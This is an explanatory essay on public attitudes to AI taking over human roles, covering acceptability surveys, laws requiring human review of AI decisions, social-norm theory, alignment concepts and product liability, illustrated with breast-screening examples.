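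For each use, the researchers calculated the share of people who ticked each of the five descriptions, then used those shares to predict the use's average acceptability rating. They predicted each rating with a formula fitted to the other 99 uses. The five qualities accounted for 91.4% of the variation in average acceptability, while risk and benefit alone accounted for 69.6%. A government that showed only that an AI system was safe and useful could therefore fail to address a good part of the opposition.

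Letting AI determine criminal sentences without human review shows how the formula works. It was one of the least acceptable uses, with an average rating of 1.85. For uses by organisations, Eriksson and colleagues' formula begins at 5.92 and adds or subtracts points according to the share of people who ticked each quality:

| Quality | Share who ticked it for AI sentencing | Points if everyone ticked it | Points for AI sentencing |
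|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 91% | −1.64 | −1.49 |
| Benefit | 20% | +1.05 | +0.21 |
| Dishonesty | 39% | −2.27 | −0.89 |
| Unnaturalness | 50% | −2.62 | −1.31 |
| Reduced accountability | 62% | −0.99 | −0.61 |

The total is 1.83, almost exactly the rating people gave. If the system became so reliable that nobody considered it risky, and nothing else changed, the formula would give 3.3, which is still on the unacceptable side. If everyone also saw a benefit, it would give about 4.2, barely above neutral. These figures are only a rough guide, because the formula compares different uses and can't show what would happen if one of them improved. The estimated effect of benefit was also not statistically significant for organisations. Still, the figures suggest that better performance would remove much of the objection to AI sentencing without making people enthusiastic about it.

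Reduced accountability made a significant difference for organisations but not for personal uses. This makes sense, since someone who lets AI order her groceries usually has only herself to answer to. Yet the use where people most often saw reduced accountability, out of all 100, was a personal one. It was citing AI advice to justify a personal decision, such as telling a partner that the relationship is over because an AI recommended it, and its average rating was 2.08. People seem to expect someone who ends a relationship to take responsibility for the decision, much as they expect a judge to.

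Two uses can be equally unpopular for different reasons. A romantic relationship with an AI robot and a robot that looks after children both had an average rating of 1.89. But 86% of people thought the childcare robot was risky, while 42% thought the same of the romantic relationship, which 97% called unnatural. A long safety record might make parents more comfortable with the childcare robot, but it would probably do much less to change opinions of the romantic relationship.

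"Unnatural" is the least satisfying of the five explanations. People may choose it because they have noticed something real, such as the absence of a person who can love them back, or because they dislike the idea and can't say why. In the second case, it mostly restates the rating it is supposed to explain.

People who dislike a use might tick every negative quality, so Eriksson and colleagues also ran a strict check. They measured each quality by averaging the views of people who accepted a use and people who rejected it. The five qualities then accounted for 46.6% of the variation, which is substantial but much less than before the check. The predictions also concern average ratings, not individual ones. Differences between the uses explained only 36.7% of the variation in individual ratings, so a use that most people accept can still have many opponents.

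### Whether principled objections last

Even sincere objections can fade. Some nineteenth-century Americans condemned life insurance as gambling on death, but it later became an ordinary purchase. In an example closer to AI, Earp and colleagues note that many patients once expected doctors to decide for them and now expect to share in the decision. Opposition to genetically modified food, by contrast, has lasted for decades in much of Europe.

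Some evidence suggests that moral opposition to AI is hard to change. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports on a paper by de Mello and colleagues, who found that people with strong moral objections tended to keep them whatever the consequences. People who scored one standard deviation higher on the researchers' measure of moralisation used AI 42% less, even when using it would have benefited them. In some cases the researchers had recorded people's convictions 573 days before the behaviour, so people weren't simply inventing a principle to explain an existing habit.

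De Mello and colleagues also found that attitudes to AI in art, legal work, chatbots and romance were correlated, as if many people had a single view of AI. Some of the opposition to AI therapists could therefore come from people who dislike AI in any role. However, a general dislike can't explain why clergy scored more than three points higher than file clerks in Friis and Riley's survey. People seem to have both a general attitude to AI and views about particular roles.

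People's current use of AI is the best evidence that objections might fade. Users of Replika have described caring about their AI companions much as they would about friends or partners, according to research that Earp and colleagues cite, and some people turn to chatbots for support they might otherwise seek from a therapist. In Eriksson and colleagues' survey, people with experience of a particular use generally found it more acceptable. The typical correlation was 0.34 for personal uses and 0.21 for uses by organisations, where people may not have chosen to encounter AI.

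But people can use an AI therapist without approving of it. Someone who confides in a chatbot while she waits six months for an appointment may still believe that therapists should be human. The correlations don't show that use leads to approval either, because people who already approve of AI are more likely to try it. To show that experience changed people's minds, a study would have to follow the same people before and after they used an AI therapist.

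Another way to test whether people object to AI on principle is to find out whether a large enough improvement would change their minds. In *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, Chan and Kurtis (2026) registered an experiment with about 1,500 American adults to measure how much better AI would have to be before they accepted it in roles such as judge. The improvement can be in performance, equal treatment or cost, and some participants consider AI that works alone, others AI under human oversight. A person who would accept an AI judge that made half as many mistakes has a strong preference for human judges, but not an absolute objection to replacing them.

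The 12% of occupations considered off-limits may not stay that way, and opposition may not disappear once the software improves. The same people gave both Harvard ratings while imagining two kinds of AI, so nobody has observed support rise from 30% to 58% of occupations over time. Real opinion may move more slowly, especially if the first AI judges or therapists make well-publicised mistakes.

### Where the law draws the line

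Legislators have begun to reserve some decisions and services for humans before public opinion has settled. Most of these laws let AI help with the work but specify what a person must still do.

| Law | What it permits as help | What it forbids as replacement | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | AI can inform a person who makes the decision | Decisions by AI alone that have legal or similarly serious effects, with exceptions | Since May 2018 |
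| EU AI Act, Article 14 | AI can do high-risk work under effective human oversight | High-risk systems that people can't properly oversee, override or stop | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Illinois therapy law | AI can handle administration and help with records | AI that conducts therapy or makes therapeutic decisions independently | Since August 2025 |
| California's No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947) | AI can recommend discipline or dismissal | Discipline or dismissal based solely on AI | From July 2027 |

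Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to an important decision "based solely on automated processing". The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must still be able to ask for human intervention and contest the result. The article therefore protects access to a human more than it protects any particular human role.

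An organisation could try to get around the word "solely" by having someone approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had scored her. SCHUFA said it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Under this ruling, a system can replace a person's decision even if its makers describe it as advice.

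The ruling protects well against people signing off on decisions without really reviewing them. But a lender who nearly always follows the score may still be checking it carefully, so a court would need to know what information she had, how long she spent, and whether she could go against the score without getting into trouble.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act instead regulates how developers design high-risk systems. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for their tendency to trust it too much, reject its output and stop it. This doesn't generally reserve the decision for a person. Under Article 14, an AI system could rank or even reject job applicants as long as someone could oversee it effectively, though Article 22 of the GDPR might then apply. The Act comes closest to reserving a role in its introductory recitals, under which AI may support judges but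 shouldn't make the final decision for them.

Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since July 2026, postponed it. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, including recruitment, credit scoring and the courts. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, which probably includes most mammogram software.

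Illinois reserves a whole service, therapy, for licensed professionals. Its 2025 law, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, lets therapists use AI for tasks such as scheduling, billing and preparing notes, but the patient must consent in writing if the AI works from a recording of a session. Therapists can also use treatment plans drafted by AI if they review and approve them. AI can't communicate with patients as a therapist would, and companies can't offer AI therapy to the public. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

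The Illinois law doesn't closely follow public repugnance. It exempts religious counselling, although clergy were the occupation people least wanted AI to take over. It also exempts self-help material that isn't presented as therapy, so it probably doesn't cover a person who tells an ordinary chatbot about her depression. She can get emotional support from software, but a company can't sell it to her as treatment. This distinction makes sense if the main danger is that patients will trust an unqualified service because it is called therapy. It offers less protection to someone who already depends on a chatbot that was never presented as a therapist.

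Managers in almost every occupation make decisions about discipline and dismissal. California's SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, prohibits employers from relying "solely" on an automated system for these decisions, according to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026). If an employer relies "primarily" on the system, a person must corroborate the result using the data behind it or other evidence, such as personnel files and witness interviews. The employer can't use the result if that person can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

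National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives the example of software that reviews timecards and flags an employee as chronically absent. A human reviewer checks her file and finds that she was on protected leave. Even a perfect count of her absences wouldn't have helped her. She needed someone who could see that the usual rule didn't apply to her and had the authority to stop the dismissal.

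The law is also meant to preserve answerability. An employer that relied primarily on AI must tell the employee so in writing, confirm that a human corroborated the result, and name someone she can contact. She can ask for a description of the data about her that the system used. Senator Jerry McNerney's office, which sponsored the bill, says automated systems have already led to people being fired by mistake. But according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), the penalty may be only $500. A large company might hardly notice that amount, although the state's Labor Commissioner can also seek remedies such as reinstatement. The law doesn't define "primarily", so employers and employees will probably argue in court about the same problem that arose with SCHUFA's scores.

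SB 947 covers much less than its nickname suggests. Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2025 that would also have applied to hiring, promotion and job assignments, as National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) describes. The new law doesn't stop an employer from letting software reject job applicants by itself, though California's rules against discrimination still apply. The decline in young people's employment has come mostly from reduced hiring, so the law leaves out many of the people with the most to lose.

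California does not stop employers from replacing the role itself, either. Under a companion law, SB 951, an employer that makes a mass layoff because of AI has to say so in the notice it must already give workers, and identify the jobs and functions it is automating. An employer that wants to dismiss one clerk for poor attendance based on an AI report therefore needs a person to check the evidence, while one that wants to replace a hundred clerks with AI only has to give notice.

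California has gone further for some professions. AB 1979 prohibits hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, though AI can still advise, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. Another new law prevents lawyers from handing core work over entirely to AI, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026). In a breast clinic where one radiologist reads each scan, AB 1979 would presumably allow software to mark suspicious areas but not to clear women without the radiologist. It is less clear whether the law would forbid a clinic with two readers from replacing one with software, since a licensed professional would still judge every scan.

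## What it means for a system to meet expectations

A breast clinic could obey all these laws and still fail to do what its patients expect. A woman who says she expects a doctor to look at her scan may mean that she predicts one will, hopes one will, or thinks the clinic owes it to her. The clinic needs to know which she means before it can decide whether to change the software, correct its leaflet or leave things as they are.

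### Four meanings of "expect"

| Meaning | What it concerns | What a woman invited for screening might think |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | What the system will do | Two people will read my scan |
| Personal preference | What she wants for herself | I'd like my result tomorrow, whoever reads the scan |
| Belief about what others do | How other people behave | Most clinics have two people read each scan |
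| Belief about what others think ought to be done | What other people approve of or require | Most people think a doctor should look at every scan |

Empirical expectations are beliefs about what happens, including predictions about a system and beliefs about what other people do. A belief about what others think should be done is a normative expectation. It differs from a person's own moral opinion, so a radiologist might think one reader is enough while knowing that nearly all her colleagues think two are necessary.

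A clinic can satisfy one kind of expectation and fail another. Suppose it announces that software has replaced the second reader. A woman who reads the announcement will correctly predict how her scan is read, and she may be pleased if she mainly wants a fast result. But if she believes most people think two humans should look, the clinic has failed her normative expectation. Now suppose another clinic catches the same cancers but keeps both readers, and shows them the software's marks first without telling patients. Two people do look at every scan, but a woman who predicted that they would form their own opinions is wrong.

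### How a social norm works

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society*, uses these distinctions to define a social norm. A rule is a social norm in a group if enough members know that it applies to a certain kind of situation and prefer to follow it on two conditions:

- They believe that enough other members follow it (an empirical expectation).
- They believe that enough other members think they ought to follow it (a normative expectation). Some people also need to believe that others might punish or reward them.

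The group follows the norm when enough members believe these conditions hold. A norm can exist while hardly anyone follows it, because people would follow it if they thought others did.

Radiologists in a clinic might have a rule that they examine the whole scan before opening the software's result. A radiologist who follows the rule because her colleagues do, and because they would think badly of her if she didn't, is following a social norm. If the clinic then installs a dashboard showing that most radiologists open the software's result within five seconds, she may stop following the rule because she no longer believes that the others follow it, even though nobody has changed their mind about what radiologists ought to do.

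In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, Bicchieri (2014) contrasts social norms with moral norms, which people follow whatever others do. You can reasonably excuse not paying your dues by saying that nobody else pays, but you can't excuse killing a prisoner by saying that others do it. Principled objections to an AI judge may be unconditional in the same way. If so, learning that other countries use AI judges wouldn't change people's minds.

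She also separates norms from conventions, such as bowing or shaking hands to greet a stranger. Breaking a convention mostly harms the person who breaks it, while breaking a norm harms others. Software that marked suspicious areas in green when every rival product used red would break a convention and confuse readers. If it let a reader approve fifty scans without opening them, it would help her break a norm, which would put patients at risk.

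Screening software can behave in a way that fits or breaks a rule people hold, but it doesn't follow norms in Bicchieri's sense, because it has no beliefs about what the people who work with it think of it. For a new technology, there may be no such rule yet. People form empirical expectations largely by watching what others do, and few patients have had a chance to see how other clinics use AI. Many of their expectations probably come from the human role the software is entering.

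### Individual and collective expectations

A collective expectation is one that members of a group share and know they share. It differs from an average of what they want. Every woman screened might prefer her result the same day, but if nobody thinks a clinic does wrong by taking a week, same-day results are not a norm. A norm can also bind people who dislike it. If 70 of a hospital's 100 radiologists think two people should read every scan, and everyone knows this, the other 30 are under pressure to comply even though they would prefer to read alone.

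People can also be wrong about what the group thinks. The psychologist Robyn Dawes reported in 1972 that all the landlords interviewed in Oregon said they would rent to an unmarried couple but estimated that only half of other landlords would. A norm can survive after most people have privately abandoned it, because each thinks the others still believe in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, many norms are inefficient and even widely unpopular.

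Bicchieri writes that people's behaviour is more reliably related to what they think their group believes than to their own moral opinions. She gives the example of bribery, which remains widespread and tolerated even though many people condemn it and the law forbids it. Similarly, a hospital trying to predict how its staff will use a system could ask radiologists whether they personally approve of checking the software, get unanimous support, and still find that few of them check. To measure the norm, the hospital would need to ask radiologists what they think their colleagues believe.

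### The driverless-car dilemma

Even when people agree on a rule for everyone, they may not want it applied to themselves. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of Americans about a driverless car that must kill either several pedestrians or its own passenger.

In the first survey, of 182 people, 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. When respondents rated how cars should be programmed, from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise deaths), the median answer was 85. Only 67% thought cars would be programmed to minimise deaths. Approval depended on how many pedestrians would be saved, since in a second survey just 23% supported sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian.

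Respondents were much less keen to own a car that would sacrifice its passengers. In a survey of 259 people, those who imagined travelling with a relative gave a median likelihood of 19 on a 100-point scale for buying a car that would sacrifice them both, against 50 for a car that protected its passengers. In another survey, 267 people divided 100 points between ways of programming a car. The self-sacrificing car got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for other people to have, but 33 as a car to buy for themselves.

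Respondents also disliked the idea of a law that would make everyone accept the same rule. Average support for legally enforcing the sacrifice stayed below the midpoint in every scenario. In the last survey, of 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 without such regulation and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that a rule meant to save lives could therefore cause more deaths than it prevented. Suppose ordinary cars kill 1,000 people a year and driverless cars would kill 100 if everybody used them. The rule might reduce that 100 to 95, but if it persuaded half of drivers to keep their ordinary cars, about 550 people would die.

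Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, in which each person gains by ignoring a rule that would benefit everyone. Bicchieri argues that a norm can solve such dilemmas by changing how people rank the outcomes. Her rankings apply to any two people who each choose whether to cooperate. Here, cooperating means choosing the car that minimises deaths.

| Your choice and the other person's | Your ranking without a norm | Your ranking with a norm |
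|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | Second | Best |
| Only the other cooperates | Best | Third |
| Only you cooperate | Worst | Worst |
| Neither cooperates | Third | Second |

Without the norm, you do better by choosing the protective car whatever the other person does. With it, cooperating is better only if the other person cooperates too, so your best choice depends on what you expect them to do. That would be a problem for cars, because a driver can't see how her neighbour's car would behave in a crash and has little reason to believe that others are following the rule.

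The surveys measured what people thought was right, what they predicted and what they wanted to buy, but not what they thought others believed, so they don't show that a social norm of self-sacrifice exists. Respondents received 25 cents each, weren't necessarily representative of Americans, and judged crashes whose outcomes were certain, as they rarely are in real crashes. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) warns against drawing early conclusions from surveys of this kind. The purchase figures are especially doubtful, because nobody was buying a car. Still, the same conflict is easy to recognise in medical screening, where a woman might agree that a service should save its radiologists for high-risk scans but want two radiologists to read her own scan.

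### Direct and social alignment

A car that always protects its passengers does what its owner wants but puts other people at risk. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment from social alignment. A system is directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, whatever the effect on others. It is socially aligned if its goals are consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

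They illustrate the difference with two imaginary developers. Ted wants his software to screen job applicants without racial bias, so he removes race from the training data. The software learns to use names, addresses and schools instead, and its decisions are still biased. This is a failure of direct alignment, because the software doesn't do what Ted wanted. Mark builds a recommendation system that keeps people on a social network, finds that it increases political polarisation, and leaves it running. His system has direct alignment but not social alignment. If Ted hadn't cared about bias, the same software could also have had direct alignment without social alignment.

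Better engineering may help Ted, but Mark's system already works as he intended. Korinek and Balwit argue that social alignment will generally require outside intervention, such as laws, markets or social norms. In screening, the hospital operates the system, and software that cut its reading time could satisfy the hospital while causing more women to undergo needless tests. The women screened usually can't choose another system.

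But Korinek and Balwit define social alignment largely by welfare, so a system could be socially aligned without meeting people's expectations. For example, a service that secretly introduced accurate software might improve women's health and harm nobody, yet breach the women's expectation to be told.

### Standards that fit a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that an AI system should follow standards appropriate to its social role, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. They reject satisfying everyone's preferences, suitably added up, as the alternative to simply doing what the operator wants.

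They argue that people construct preferences from their values, reasons and social norms, so a preference is evidence of what someone cares about rather than the thing itself. Preferences also change, conflict between situations and adapt to what is available. A system that aimed to satisfy them would have to decide which ones count, and it couldn't do that from the preferences alone.

Developers already rely on standards more than they admit, according to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. They typically ask raters whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, which is a question about how well it meets a standard, yet they usually describe the training as matching human preferences. A rater can judge a polite refusal to be the right answer even if she would not want to receive it herself.

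Adding up preferences brings further problems. Most users might say they would enjoy a model that could write copyrighted stories, but a simple count of users' preferences would ignore the writers who own those stories. If most raters don't notice a kind of discrimination, a model trained on their average judgement will probably reproduce it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore want standards that each person affected could accept, "on grounds that none can reasonably reject". They think such standards are also more practical, since people who could never agree on how to rank every outcome may still agree that driverless cars should obey the rules of the road.

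This approach explains why the same screening program should meet different standards in different roles. When it marks scans, it is an assistant, so it should show the radiologist where to look and make its mistakes easy to spot. When it acts as a second reader, it provides a separate opinion, so it should not share the first reader's blind spots. A hospital that asked only whether its staff liked the program could miss this difference.

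Deciding who counts as affected is hard. Screening affects the women who attend, the staff who read the scans, taxpayers, and patients who wait longer for other scans when radiologists are busy. If each of them could block a standard, the service could never change anything. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people a system could harm most, who also tend to know more about the harm. That's sensible, but someone still has to decide who those people are. A radiologist who could lose her job and a woman whose cancer the software could miss might each claim priority.

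People may also fail to agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a system could follow standards people would agree to if they bargained, or that each group could run its own system where this does little harm to others. Hypothetical agreement can help fill small gaps in a rule, but it gives a lot of power to whoever works out what people would have agreed to. Separate systems suit writing assistants better than roads or a national screening service. Where a system could seriously harm outsiders, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that people will at least negotiate minimum safety standards. The driverless-car surveys suggest that even minimum standards could be hard to agree on when they put the buyer at risk. Combining views that still conflict is a problem for the design process.

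Some roles have no settled standards. A radiologist's duties have developed over decades, but nobody has long experience of what an AI companion should do for a lonely user. For general-purpose assistants, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose the ideal of a good assistant, who doesn't presume to know what users want, leaves hard choices to them and refuses to harm others for them. They acknowledge that this isn't a definitive answer and that society will have to decide the standards. Borrowing standards from a human role is also risky because some of them are bad. People once expected secretaries to put up with insults, and an AI secretary that did the same could teach its users to keep expecting this.

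### The safety a person is entitled to expect

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) already treats a product, including software, as defective if it "does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. This standard doesn't depend on what any particular person expects. Manufacturers must compensate people injured by a defective product, even if nobody was careless.

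The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date the EU confirmed in a May 2026 correction. Some summaries give 9 December, which is the deadline for member states to change their laws, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. On 8 October 2026, the Law Commission in Britain opened a consultation on treating software and AI as products too, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

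The word "entitled" makes the test objective, so the level of safety a patient is entitled to doesn't depend on whether she assumes that software never misses a cancer or that all software is unreliable. A company also can't lower the standard by telling people to expect little. Genorma's *Reinforced role of European standards in the context of the new Directive* explains that a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, because the test is what the public at large is entitled to expect.

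A court must consider all the circumstances, including how the manufacturer presents the product, how people can reasonably be expected to use it, whether it continues to learn after sale, and the needs of its intended users. A product isn't defective merely because a better one exists. If a product is meant to prevent harm, the court must also consider any failure to prevent it. This rule might apply to screening software, although a single missed cancer wouldn't prove a defect, since human readers miss cancers too.

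Foreseeable use could matter more. Experiments have shown that radiologists often follow wrong suggestions, so a manufacturer would find it hard to argue that it expected them to catch every mistake. The directive also doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability when someone else contributed to the damage, so a company whose defective software missed a cancer would owe the patient the same compensation even if a radiologist had approved the result.

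The legal test is narrower than what people mean by meeting expectations. It covers death, injury and damage to property or data, so a woman who was unharmed but never learned that software had read her scan would have no claim. The test is also vague for new products. Judges can decide what safety people are entitled to from a car by comparing it with a century of other cars, but they will partly have to create the standard for an AI system that gives medical advice.

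### Expectations a system should not meet

Some expectations are based on a mistake. A woman might believe that a clear mammogram means she has no cancer, but no screening service can guarantee that, because even two human readers miss some cancers. The clinic should correct her belief, because she might otherwise ignore a lump. But a mistaken prediction can still reveal a reasonable demand. A woman who wrongly believes that two people read her scan may also think that two people should, and telling her the truth addresses only the first belief.

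Other expectations are prejudiced. Bicchieri discusses communities where relatives expect a man to kill a sister who has damaged the family's honour, and despise him if he refuses. This meets her definition of a social norm, which describes what a group expects without justifying it. In a more ordinary case, a company's customers might expect its receptionists to be young women. Recruitment software that learned this preference would meet a widely shared expectation but harm the applicants it rejected.

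One test, in the spirit of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, is whether someone could justify the expectation to the people it disadvantages. The company can tell a qualified man of 50 only that customers would rather see someone else. A woman who asks for a female radiographer to take her mammogram is also choosing by sex, but her reason is privacy during an intimate examination, which a male radiographer could reasonably accept.

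Habit can also lower expectations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, who argue that people's preferences adapt to what is available to them. Patients who have never received an explanation from a clinic may stop wanting one. Bicchieri adds that people tend to conclude that whatever usually happens must be right, so habit can change what they think ought to happen as well as what they predict. Meeting expectations is therefore not enough, because a company could do so by disappointing its customers until they expect less.

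It's hard to tell whether people have lowered their expectations or changed their minds. Patients who accept software as a second reader after five years may have given up objecting, or they may have seen that it works. A service could ask them whether they would still accept it if a second human reader were available at a stated cost. Their answers wouldn't be conclusive, because people may not be able to imagine an alternative they have never had.

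Refusing expectations is also open to abuse. A hospital that wants to save money could dismiss every objection as ignorance. It should therefore have to say publicly which expectation it is refusing, and either give evidence that the people who hold it are mistaken or name who would suffer if the hospital met the expectation.

### A working definition

A system meets expectations in a particular role if:

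1. It behaves as the people relying on it have good reason to predict, and its operator tells them when that changes.
2. It follows the standards that the people it affects share for that role, or could accept on fair terms, unless the operator can publicly justify an exception.
3. It provides at least the safety people are entitled to, including those who have stopped expecting it.
4. It accommodates personal preferences where doing so doesn't impose an unfair cost on others.

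A clinic that replaced its second reader with software could meet this definition if it told women beforehand, showed that the new arrangement was at least as safe, and found that patients and staff accepted one human reader as a fair standard. If many of them still thought two people should read each scan, accuracy alone wouldn't be enough. The clinic would have to persuade them, keep the second reader, or explain why the benefit to other patients justified going ahead.

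## Surveys of what people want from AI

A clinic that wants to know whether women would accept one human reader and a computer program can start by asking them. A survey can record what people wish for, what they fear and what they have experienced. In most surveys about AI, people answer for themselves, so the results show their own preferences and predictions but little about what they think others expect.

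### How the question changes the answer

The clinic could get very different answers depending on how it asked. It is easy to agree that two doctors should read your scan when the question mentions no drawback, but some women would probably change their minds if it added that a second doctor would delay the result by two weeks. The clinic would also have to say whether it meant today's software or something better than a radiologist, since Friis and Riley found that people accept far more automation when they imagine better AI. And a woman who is happy for software to do the task of reading scans might still object to it taking over the radiologist's role.

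The answers a survey offers also affect its results. Pew Research Center (2026) asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In June 2026, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% chose the middle answer. Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 55% said harm while 34% said good. Negative views outnumbered positive ones by more than five to one in Pew's survey but by less than two to one in Quinnipiac's. The questions differ in other ways, but many people in Pew's middle group might have said AI would do more good if they had had to choose.

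Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of Americans' views on AI and found more negative than positive views in each. He included only surveys that recruited people at random, leaving out opt-in panels, which anyone can join. An opt-in poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed. A bigger opt-in sample wouldn't have fixed the error, because the problem was who joined and how carefully they answered.

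Concern about AI grew mostly between 2021 and 2025. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share of adults more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021, when the wording was slightly different, to 50% in 2025 and 52% in 2026. The last increase is small enough to be chance. Expectations about jobs have changed more recently. In 2026, 71% of adults thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 61% to 73%.

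People worry much less about their own jobs. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% of American workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year. Thubron's *Americans are using AI more, but fear of job losses is growing* gives Quinnipiac's figure as 30%, up from 21%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* describes a September 2026 poll in which more workers expected AI to make their work easier than harder, even though they tended to expect fewer jobs overall. These answers don't necessarily conflict. If AI eliminated a tenth of all jobs, there would be fewer jobs, as people predicted, but nine in ten workers would still have theirs.

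### What workers would hand over

Shao and colleagues built WORKBank, a database of which tasks workers want AI agents to do. It is much more specific than national polls, which cover AI in general and so don't help an employer decide what to automate. The database includes 844 tasks in 104 occupations and combines the views of 1,500 workers with those of 52 AI experts. The tasks come from a US government list of what each occupation does, and the researchers kept only those that workers can do on a computer and do at least monthly.

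Workers first gave a short spoken interview about what they did, which tools they used, how they carried out their three most time-consuming tasks, and how they imagined using AI. The interview was meant to help them judge their work more carefully. They then rated tasks from their own occupation, skipping any they had never done. For each task, they said how worried they would be about losing their job if AI could do the task, and how much they enjoyed it. They then rated how much they wanted AI to do it for them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely).

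This order reminds workers of what they might lose to automation before they say whether they want it. Shao and colleagues still found an average rating above 3 for 46.1% of tasks. Among workers who gave a task 3 or more, the most common reason, chosen in 69% of cases, was to free up time for more valuable work. Workers were less keen to hand over tasks they enjoyed or tasks whose automation might threaten their jobs, although both correlations were weak (−0.28 and −0.22). In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks scored above 3.

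The 46.1% is a share of tasks, not of workers, and it doesn't show that workers favour automation overall. A rating of 3 meant that someone "moderately" wanted AI to do the task, so it wasn't a neutral midpoint, and many workers might still gladly give up a task that averaged 2.8. Few tasks had strong average ratings in either direction, with only 7% averaging 4 or more and 6% averaging 2 or less.

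The averages also hide a great deal of disagreement. After Shao and colleagues accounted for workers' backgrounds and attitudes, differences between tasks explained only about 5% of the remaining variation in ratings. Most of the rest came from differences between people rating the same task. The study collected 7,016 ratings before exclusions, or at most about eight per task on average. Given this disagreement, an average of eight ratings has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so a task that scored 3.2 could easily have scored 2.8 with different workers. If WORKBank puts a task just above the line, a manager deciding whether to automate it would do better to ask the people who do it for her than to rely on the score.

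How researchers asked about fear also affected how much of it they found. When workers described how they imagined using AI, 28% expressed some concern or negative feeling, and 23% of those mentioned losing their job. That is about 6% of all participants, far below the 27% to 30% in the national polls. The polls surveyed different people at different times, but they also used a different method. In response to an open question, people mention the fears that come to mind, while a direct question also picks up fears they wouldn't have raised. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may also have kept quiet in case an employer found out. This problem would be much greater for a hospital surveying its own radiologists, which should have someone independent collect the answers.

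### The four zones

At least two AI experts judged how well existing systems could do each task. Shao and colleagues then sorted the tasks into four zones by the workers' wishes and the experts' judgements.

| Zone | Do workers want AI to do it? | Could AI do it in early 2025? | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation "Green Light" | Yes | Yes | 43% |
| Automation "Red Light" | No | Yes | 32% |
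| R&D Opportunity | Yes | Not yet | 13% |
| Low Priority | No | Not yet | 13% |

The two zones that workers favour contain 56% of tasks, but only 46.1% of tasks averaged above 3, so the zones must use a slightly lower cut-off. What workers wanted correlated only weakly with what AI could do (0.17). Almost a third of tasks were in the Red Light zone, where employers could automate work against the wishes of the people doing it.

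Shao and colleagues also matched the tasks to start-ups backed by Y Combinator, an American investment firm, and found 41% of the matches in the Red Light and Low Priority zones. They call this a mismatch. But those zones contain 44% of the tasks, so start-ups were choosing tasks almost as if they ignored workers' wishes. That may still be concerning, but it doesn't show that investors prefer work that people want to keep.

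Workers and experts also disagreed about how much a person should be involved, choosing the same level on the Human Agency Scale for only 26.9% of tasks. For 47.5% of tasks, workers chose a higher level than the experts thought necessary, and Shao and colleagues report on the project's website that the gap was two levels for 16.4% of tasks. For the remaining quarter or so, workers chose less involvement than the experts did. An equal partnership was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations.

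The question was about how much collaboration a task would *need*, so this gap may reflect more than workers' wish to keep their jobs. Workers may know about parts of the job that outsiders miss, such as a client who gives the real reason for a request only on the phone. The experts know more about what AI can do. Where the two groups disagree, an employer should try the system on real work before assuming that either is right.

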